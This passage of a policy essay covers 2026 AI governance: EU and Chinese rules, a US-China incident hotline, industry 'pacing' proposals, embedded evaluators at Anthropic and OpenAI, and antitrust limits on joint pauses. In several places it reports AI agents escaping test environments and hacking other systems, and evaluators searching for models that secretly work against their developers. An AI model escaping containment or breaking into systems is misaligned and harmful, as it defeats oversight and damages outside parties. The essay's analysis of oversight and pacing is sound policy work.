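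A company can ask for a common rule out of duty or because it would gain from the rule, and the public can benefit either way. The company's motive matters more when legislators settle the details. A company that acts from duty should accept clauses that burden it more than its rivals, such as a limit on the speed of development that would shrink its lead.

Wheeler is as suspicious of the companies as Sacks is, but he wants more government and Sacks wants less. Writing about an earlier White House plan in *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler says that "Power does not regulate itself." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the G7 offer with changes, so that governments and civil society help to set the standards and someone enforces them. That seems a better answer to capture than refusing to regulate, because if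 officials reject every rule that a large company supports, a company can block a rule by endorsing it.

### Europe's powers and its fear of falling behind

The European Union had binding law before the incidents of 2026, but it couldn't enforce the parts about general-purpose models until 2 August. Since then, the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

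A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, or eleven days of revenue, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is a few minutes' revenue. In the hospital case, launching early gains A $150 million after expected damages, so a 7.5% chance of a $2 billion fine would be enough to make A wait. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, but a much smaller fine would also make A wait if it were likely enough.

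The Commission may soon test its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the companies have a good defence, because the law exempts research. If the lawyers are right, the European law, like the American review before release, applies only after testing, which has been the most dangerous stage so far.

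European governments want a larger AI industry too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU finalised its Digital Omnibus the same summer, postponing parts of the AI Act. The delay mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to the news agency Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders in Dublin in November that Europe planned seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for technological independence.

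Europe therefore relaxed rules that many of its own businesses would have had to follow, but kept to its timetable for rules that mostly affect American developers. The motive may not be cynical, since the best-known recent dangers did come from frontier models, but it is easier for a government to be strict with companies based elsewhere. Europe would face a harder test if a European developer, such as France's Mistral, reached the frontier and asked for more time to comply.

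Moral arguments probably influenced policy more in Europe than in Washington, at least at first. European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, largely to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, before any AI agent had broken out of a test. Concerns about competitiveness better explain the later delays, and incidents explain the planned investigations.

### China's rules and the hotline

China has had binding rules for AI companies for years, though American officials sometimes talk as if it had none to slow its companies down. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security.

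The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and the measures use it broadly. They forbid discrimination and false information, and they also forbid content that undermines state power or national unity, so a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party counts as a security failure. The government's fear of losing political control explains these rules better than a fear of losing control of AI does.

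The measures also exempt companies and researchers who develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore train and test a very dangerous model in private without being subject to the measures, although ordinary laws against hacking would still apply. The frameworks that Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make compulsory would fill part of this gap. Chinese law is stricter than American federal law about what a chatbot may tell the public, but without compulsory frameworks it isn't necessarily stricter about catastrophic risk.

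China also seeks advantage by helping to write international rules. Brookings reports that China has used its annual AI conference in Shanghai to build support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the Trump administration has favoured voluntary measures and rapid adoption. A country that hosts negotiations can steer them toward standards that its own companies can easily meet. It may still want those standards to work, for the same reason a company may.

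The United States and China have found it easiest to cooperate on accidents. In May, shortly before Trump travelled to China, Axios described reports of possible coordination as a sign that neither side wanted a dangerous arms race. In September, the White House took its first steps towards an incident hotline.

Such a hotline could help prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack and retaliate before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. A quick call could explain the accident and help the power company shut the agents out. Neither country would have to slow down, share its models or accept second place, which is probably why rivals can agree on a hotline when they can agree on little else. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963,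 a few months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

Convincing Chinese officials that the incident was an accident would be harder. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so the officials would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did. An American company might not want to give those records to a rival state, because they could reveal how its most advanced model works.

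## Can rival developers slow down together?

In 2026, people inside the AI companies attempted what they called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. This is harder than setting up an incident hotline, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Many people at the companies said they wanted pacing, but few were willing to go first.

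### What the employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. Jared Kaplan also signed, five months after explaining why Anthropic would no longer promise to pause alone. The signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

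*Pacing the Frontier* says that pressure from rivals discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the world would have that option later, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

Fortune (2026) calls this wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules. The vagueness probably also attracted signatures, since people who wanted a long pause and people who only wanted a way to stop in an emergency could both agree to it. In a personal comment beside the statement, for example, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

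John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where each company will wait only if it expects the others to. Employees at every company can see from a public list of names that their counterparts elsewhere are also worried, but not whether a rival is waiting. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

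According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was a response to an accident and didn't depend on what anyone else did. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his own plan on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

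The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

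The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on somebody being able to check that companies keep their promises.

Three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman then agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

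Only Altman backed his endorsement with a practical step. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and added that the company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without committing to an evaluator, a delay or a date. David Sacks responded by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the essay was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". His dare was a reasonable test of their commitment, though he presumably expected them to fail it.

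### Anthropic's November steps

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlines a law and describes what Anthropic had done without one. The law would rest on five principles.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
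| Embedded evaluators | Give them roughly employee-like access at every frontier developer |
| Speed limit | Ban the use of a much stronger model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator decides |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security |

These rules would apply to models before release, which is when the worst incidents of the summer happened. They are also stricter than the bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Amodei now wanted licensed testers, a government power to block models through an administrative process instead of a court, and freedom for states to go further than federal law in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness even if they obeyed the law, a proposal Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Amodei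 seems to have listened to the bill's critics, though an essay commits Anthropic to less than a new draft of the bill would.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

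Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as an experiment and a small first step towards the legal speed limit Amodei wants.

### How much time a six-week delay buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, tried to estimate how much these steps would delay dangerous AI. It models how AI progress might unfold under a given policy and estimates how long that policy would delay certain milestones. The outcomes vary widely, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the medians.

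| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

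The first figure is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's researchers 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, they lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, and later models should speed up research much more than the next one.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has no reason to overstate what his measures would achieve. But its figures don't contradict his claim that six weeks is substantial, because launching a model six weeks late could lose Anthropic many customers while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

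The delay also wasn't mainly meant to buy time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit could far exceed two or three days of extra safety research. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it will. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was now refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. The chance of a whistleblower is some reassurance, but an outside evaluator who could look at the training schedule would be better.

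### The evaluators' first weeks

Anthropic has moved fastest on evaluators. Six days after Amodei's first essay, it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which for Anthropic is about $200 million a year, or slightly more than a day's revenue. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them.

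In October Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR will publish its results, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR fits that description better than Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside Anthropic.

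METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is what a speed limit would need to control. METR states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and how far its conclusions depended on it.

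METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Its willingness to publish this disagreement suggests that it wasn't only trying to please Anthropic.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as pilots:

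- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", but says that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
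- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fall far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the four assessors OpenAI chose but agrees with the criticism. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is plausible, but didn't mention the stronger pledge Altman had made in September. Each assessor gets access only to what OpenAI thinks its study needs, whereas an employee could follow a suspicion from one project to another.

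Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These are decent protections for a pilot, but if an employee sees something alarming in December, the public may not hear of it until the company's lawyers have reviewed it.

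| Developer | Response to the September plan | Main public steps or commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Evaluators, a delayed training run, a 14-day wait, paused launches |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and promised evaluators | Four pilots with limited access |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the direction | The Accord's promise of an outside audit |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | The Accord's promise of an outside audit |
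| Meta | Its chief scientist had signed the July statement | The Accord's promise of an outside audit |

None of the entries for Anthropic's rivals limits how fast they develop AI. The agreement of 12 September has therefore produced more inspection at two companies and a modest slowdown at one.

### What competition law allows

Amodei's second step would need rivals to agree on limits, which could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

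*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows how the risk varies with the design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models, and all resume once the problem is fixed.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk |
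|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still halts another's work |
| Developers sign a joint agreement to stop | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

To make a pause work, companies would need a firm commitment, a duty to notify one another, and checks and penalties for cheating. A prosecutor would look for the same things to help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

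A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI developers less harshly because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But their lawyers would still have to warn them about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who needn't follow a lenient federal policy.

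Felstead wants federal guidance on when safety agreements are acceptable. By June the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions had asked them to protect safety work. A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels would be a simpler solution, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it, but Congress hasn't passed one.

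Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pilots were unilateral decisions, so they belong in the table's first row. Altman was therefore right that the companies could start without an exemption. The law is a good reason not to sign a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why a company hasn't let in evaluators.

### Checking a rival's promise

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

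As METR's redacted report shows, the details that would prove to OpenAI that Anthropic had slowed down are often the ones that would help OpenAI catch up. An intermediary could solve this problem by looking at the evidence and passing on only the conclusion. METR is well placed to do this because it now works inside both companies. But neither company has asked METR to tell the other whether it is keeping to a common pace. If they did, the arrangement would look much like the shared auditor in Felstead's middle row.

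Hidden progress is harder to rule out. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it could miss a breakthrough in another project. OpenAI has since published data over time on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent sign. A sudden improvement in such data might reveal that a company was speeding up, as long as it kept publishing and included all its models.

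Another problem with a waiting period is that somebody has to decide which models are good enough to trigger it. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores ten points higher than the last one on some test. A company could train three models, each four points better than the last, and use each one immediately, gaining twelve points without a wait. For its own 14-day experiment, Anthropic presumably decides what advances the frontier.

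The AI Futures Project favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, though this is only a proposal for now. Inspectors would measure how much computing power a project uses rather than judge how capable a model is. Companies might still disguise research as other work, such as serving customers.

### Developers outside the group

A voluntary slowdown also gives developers outside the agreement a chance to catch up. If American developers worked at half speed, for example, Chinese developers would gain on them. The leaders would expect this, so they might abandon the agreement before it happened.

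Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators and the other safeguards at every frontier company. If Congress agreed, this would deal with domestic outsiders. Until then, ordinary start-ups pose fairly little danger, because few could afford enough computing power to reach the frontier. The more serious outsiders are companies that already have it, including some in China.

### Agreement with China

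For the global step, Amodei suggests starting with whatever is easiest. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and limiting the speed at which AI improves itself would be harder still. He thinks a country that slows from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

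That comparison makes AI treaties look a bit more workable than they are, since missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. Amodei accepts that checking compliance would be difficult. So far the two governments have taken only first steps towards the hotline, and Chinese officials and commentators have treated his plan as an attempt to hold their country back.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much depends on China. He says Amodei seems to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United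 States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Anthropic would rather negotiate from a large lead. A pause would use up some of that lead, leaving America with less to bargain with if the talks failed. But Chinese leaders have little reason to believe a country that asks them to slow down while its own companies go faster. A short pause with a fixed end date, which neither government has proposed, could test their response while preserving most of the lead.

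### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects that all of this leaves the industry in charge. Summarizing his argument in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, and he noted in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

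Karpf's best example is the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent for long. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks an evaluator with similar skills who earned a fifth of that, or $80,000, while working beside Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for a job there. He expects a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

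OpenAI's rules partly address this serious worry by providing for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests METR hasn't been captured yet, but its access is only weeks old, and Anthropic decides what the public can read. Amodei has also moved closer to Karpf's position since September, because his November principles would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. They still disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf doesn't trust Anthropic to shape them at all, and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could do far more with its existing powers.

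Steps that a company takes alone can still make a common rule more likely. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as showing that it believes in his five principles. Lifland, who wants much more, thinks even a 14-day wait is good practice for a longer one. Anthropic will have to work out which models the wait covers, what counts as capabilities research, and how to stop an engineer from using the new model anyway. A regulator would need to answer the same questions before imposing a 60-day wait on every company. Companies would also find it harder to call the rule unworkable if one of them had already tried it.

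The demonstration has limits, because Anthropic had just raised more money than any company before it and could absorb a six-week delay. A developer short of capital might not survive the same delay, and two weeks without a new model is much easier to bear than three months. Anthropic says it will postpone training beyond January if necessary, but by then its rivals may have stronger models on the market, and a second postponement would be much more expensive than the first.
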